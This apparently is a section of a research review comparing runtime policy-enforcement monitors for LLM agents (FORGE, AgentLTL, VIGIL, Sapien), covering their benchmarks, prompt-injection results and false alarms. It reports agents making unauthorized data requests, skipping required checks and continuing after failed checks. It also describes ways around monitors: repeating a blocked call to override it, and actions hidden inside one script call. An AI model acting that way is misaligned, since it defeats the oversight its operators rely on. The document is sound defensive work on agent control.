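*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measured success in a way that does not depend on its own rules. Its system, FORGE, uses Datalog, a logic language in which a rule derives new facts from recorded ones. In simplified form, one retail rule is:

```
Deny(a) :- ChangesOrder(a), not OrderDetailsRead(a).
```

This denies any action that changes an order whose details the agent has not read. FORGE also records which messages and results could have influenced each action, so a rule can distinguish an approval the agent received from one that merely happened earlier. When FORGE refuses a call, it gives the agent the reason and often a suggestion.

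The researchers translated the policies of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, into several dozen rules each for airline and retail service. They ran 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times per model, for a total of 1,968 runs with enforcement and 1,968 without. All runs included the written policy in the prompt. The models date from November 2025 to February 2026.

| Model | Airline, no enforcement | Airline, FORGE | Retail, no enforcement | Retail, FORGE |
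|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| All three | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The airline gain is substantial, but most of it comes from GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse. The retail gain is small and could be due to chance.

The stronger evidence comes from dividing the tasks by whether FORGE refused any calls. In the 33 combinations of airline task and model where it refused at least one, success rose from 38.6% without enforcement to 69.7% with it. In the other 117, success was 84.8% either way. On retail tasks, success rose from 74.0% to 82.3% where FORGE refused a call and barely changed elsewhere. If some unrelated difference between the runs with and without enforcement had caused the improvement, success should also have risen where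 FORGE refused nothing.

Refusals seem to help here because a forbidden action often ruins the task. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, and an agent cannot easily undo a wrongful flight cancellation. FORGE blocks the cancellation, so the agent can still give the right answer. Among runs with a refusal, 52 of 68 succeeded in airline and 108 of 131 in retail. FORGE refused 85 calls for missing checks or consent, the most common reason, and another 24 for sending refunds to a destination the policy did not allow.

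The same scoring method makes success a poor measure of compliance. The researchers searched the unenforced retail runs for violations that the benchmark does not grade. In 17 runs, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those runs received full marks. In three runs, the agent changed an address after modifying the order's items, which the policy forbids, and all three received full marks because the final database was correct.

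With 32 agents running at once, the monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Average running time rose by less than 7% for the three models combined, and cost rose by less than 4%.

### When enforcement costs completed tasks

The customer-service rules forbade actions that a good agent should avoid anyway. Rules against prompt injection have to be broader, because nobody knows in advance what an attacker will ask for. The same paper tested two such sets of rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark with attacks hidden in the data an agent reads. The tests used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results as a basic defense.

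| Rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Allow an action if trusted sources justify it and its target | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Block important actions after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The last set of rules stops an agent from paying a bill because the bill is untrusted text. The middle set allows some of those actions, for instance when the user named the recipient. Under the middle set, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks as under the last set, with almost the same protection, but it still failed about a quarter of the tasks it could do without those rules.

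In *Sapien*, models wrote rules for each request, and these rules also tighten according to what the agent reads. They reduced task success far less than FORGE's general rules did, but *Sapien* used newer models, so the two results can't be compared fairly. Rules for a single request can be narrow because the user states what they want in the request. The shop's budget has to hold across requests and doesn't appear in any single customer's message.

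A third experiment with FORGE is closer to the shop's approvals. Five kinds of agent, running on GPT-4.1 from April 2025, worked together to answer medical questions. Before requesting data from the US Food and Drug Administration, an agent had to get a supervisor's approval, and approval from an earlier session did not count. In 15 runs without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests. In 15 runs with enforcement, FORGE blocked 40 such requests, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. All 30 runs reached the correct answer, and the average time rose from 59 seconds without enforcement to 67 with it. The refusal message told agents to keep asking until they succeeded, so the experiment tested whether agents could follow an approval procedure, not whether the supervisor approved the right requests.

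### Warning an agent or ending its run

After a violation, an enforcement point can either end the run or let the agent continue. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compared the two approaches in *AgentLTL*, using seven open-weight models from 2025 and 2026. In their artificial tasks, an agent has to follow a written procedure using tools that do fixed arithmetic. The tools have neutral names, such as "tool_a" and "tool_b", so that a model can't guess the procedure from what they seem to do. The procedures contain loops, branches and lists, and the correct solutions need between two and 50 tool calls.

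A program solves each task first and derives the rules from its own solution. A run's compliance score is the share of these rules that it satisfies, with more weight on some rules than others:

score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the system did not intervene. In the second, it blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the agent. In the third, it also blocked the call, and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

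| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | End after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Mean | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.747 |

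Warnings helped five of the seven models. Without enforcement, these models mostly chose the right tools but called them in the wrong order or stopped too soon. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but followed the complete sequence in only 15%. A warning arrives while the agent can still make the missing call, so runs with warnings were longer. The two models that got worse already had the highest scores, so they had the least to gain. Elkoussy and Perez say they cannot yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

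Elkoussy and Perez write that ending the run was the worst setting for four models, but their results show this only for Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Ending the run was the best setting for Qwen3.5-397B.

The scores are low because most of the weight is on rules that require calls, such as making every call in the right order and the right number of times. If the system ends a run after five of its 20 calls, the agent breaks those rules by not finishing. A stopped agent can't break the shop's identity rule, though, because it can't refund anyone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ending a run leaves work undone, but much weaker evidence that it leads to more forbidden actions.

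For the refund agent, a refusal with an explanation is the better first response because the agent can then carry out the missing check. But the shop should not copy the warning setting exactly. Under that setting, if an agent immediately repeated a blocked call with the same arguments, the system treated the repeat as a deliberate override and allowed it. Agents rarely did this in the experiment, and a wrong call to an arithmetic tool harms nobody, but a refused refund should not go through just because the agent repeated the request.

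### Training on the compliance score

A score between 0 and 1 can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on 300 simpler tasks. Compliance made up half the reward, and a correct answer and similarity to the program's solution made up a quarter each.

On the full benchmark, average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. Tool calls per task fell from 50.5 to 9.1 because the model stopped calling tools repeatedly without making progress. On 39 tasks whose procedures the model had not seen in training, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%, so it had learned more than a fixed list of procedures. One kind of task, with branches inside nested loops, stayed at zero correct answers.

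The reward had three parts, so the gains cannot be credited to the compliance score alone. Nobody has yet repeated the training with a larger model. Training also left many violations, so a trained model with a compliance score of 0.775 still needs an enforcement point. It should be blocked less often, though, which saves time and means fewer failed attempts.

### Rules taken from skill files

All these customer-service and procedure tests started with a clear policy to translate. Agents increasingly also use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools from outside suppliers. A skill's documentation may say that a file needs checking before use, but normally nothing enforces this. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, to draft formal rules from such documentation. Ordinary software rejects any rule that does not fit the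 recorded events, and a solver then checks the agent's run against the remaining rules.

One example comes from software for automated driving. An agent estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to find moving objects in the video. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before using it. In a recorded run, the agent skipped this step and validated only the final output, which had the correct format. Each call was acceptable on its own. VIGIL finds the violation by looking for an earlier validation of the same estimate. The shop needs the same kind of matching between events for customers and orders.

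Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation. They compared it with two systems that judge each call as the agent proposes it, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which read each whole run without formal rules.

| Method | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
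| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL found far more violations than the others, but it also raised an alarm on one in ten harmless runs. In one false alarm, the skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk" when it drafted the rule, so moving a single meeting counted as a violation. One violation that VIGIL missed happened inside a script, which created an archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. Only the single call to the script was visible to the monitor. A refund tool that made several payments in one call would hide them from the shop's monitor in the same way.

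The same researchers then ran skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks 216 times, with harmless substitutes for outside programs. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, of which 34 were real violations. One Databricks skill requires the agent to stop if a certain program is missing or out of date, but the agent continued after its check failed to confirm the required version. An NVIDIA skill set no limit on retries, so the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

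These results concern detection in recordings. Li and colleagues did not measure whether agents finished more or fewer tasks when VIGIL blocked their calls, and a 10% false alarm rate could block a lot of legitimate work. The checks were also slow as tested, averaging 4.38 seconds, of which drafting the rules took 4.05. A shop could draft its rules once and reuse them, which would leave about a quarter of a second for the solver.

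### How the studies compare

| Study | What the rules covered | Who wrote them | Success measured apart from compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | Identity, order of steps and refund destinations | Researchers, and a model in one test | No, a violation made a task count as failed |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Customer-service policies, approvals and prompt injection | Researchers | Yes |
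| Elkoussy and Perez | Order, branches, arguments and number of calls | A program, from its own solutions | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Required checks and use of earlier results | A model, from skill files | Task success not measured |
| *Sapien* | Calls and values needed for one request | A model, for each request | Yes |

FORGE provides the best evidence that enforcement can improve customer service, because it used an independent measure of success and the gain appeared where the monitor had refused something. Agent-C's results also support this, but they count compliance twice. In both studies, the researchers had time to translate the policies carefully and could inspect the tasks. VIGIL's false alarms are a better guide to what happens when a model translates instructions that nobody has prepared for it.

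These experiments mostly did not test overlapping calls. FORGE's speed test ran 32 agents at once, but they worked on separate tasks and did not compete for a shared limit. Both of FORGE's customer-service policies tell the agent to make one call at a time. Neither the benchmark's scoring nor FORGE's rules enforced this, and with FORGE active, 34% of the airline turns that used tools contained more than one call. According to the paper, FORGE may also decide without the latest events if a method it monitors starts several tasks internally. Agent-C adds one proposed call at a time to its history. The relevant evidence on competition over a budget is still Peng's database experiments, which used scripts instead of language models.

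Limits over long periods received even less attention. A τ-bench conversation ends within minutes, so no test required tracking refunds from one day to the next. Elkoussy and Perez's rules don't cover timing or resource use. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* notes that Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so anyone writing a rate limit has to handle timestamps by hand. The paper does include one running sum, in a demonstration with a coding agent. After 1,000 lines of changes without a passing security scan, FORGE blocks further edits until a scan passes. A passing scan resets that limit, while the shop's $1,000 budget recovers only with time.

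The shop can learn little about exits from these studies either. Ending a run after three violations is a kind of exit, but nobody took over and the arithmetic tools left nothing to clean up. Agent-C checks for unfinished obligations when the model tries to end a session and marks the ending as an error if any remain, but doesn't carry them out. ProbGuard's experiments measured what happened when a monitor stopped a household robot early, again without a handover.

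An experiment on the shop's own limits would need several agents sharing one budget for more than 24 hours of simulated time, with some payments that fail or time out. It would have to report separately the money paid out, the number of customers who got a correct result, and the number of cases left half finished when an agent stopped.
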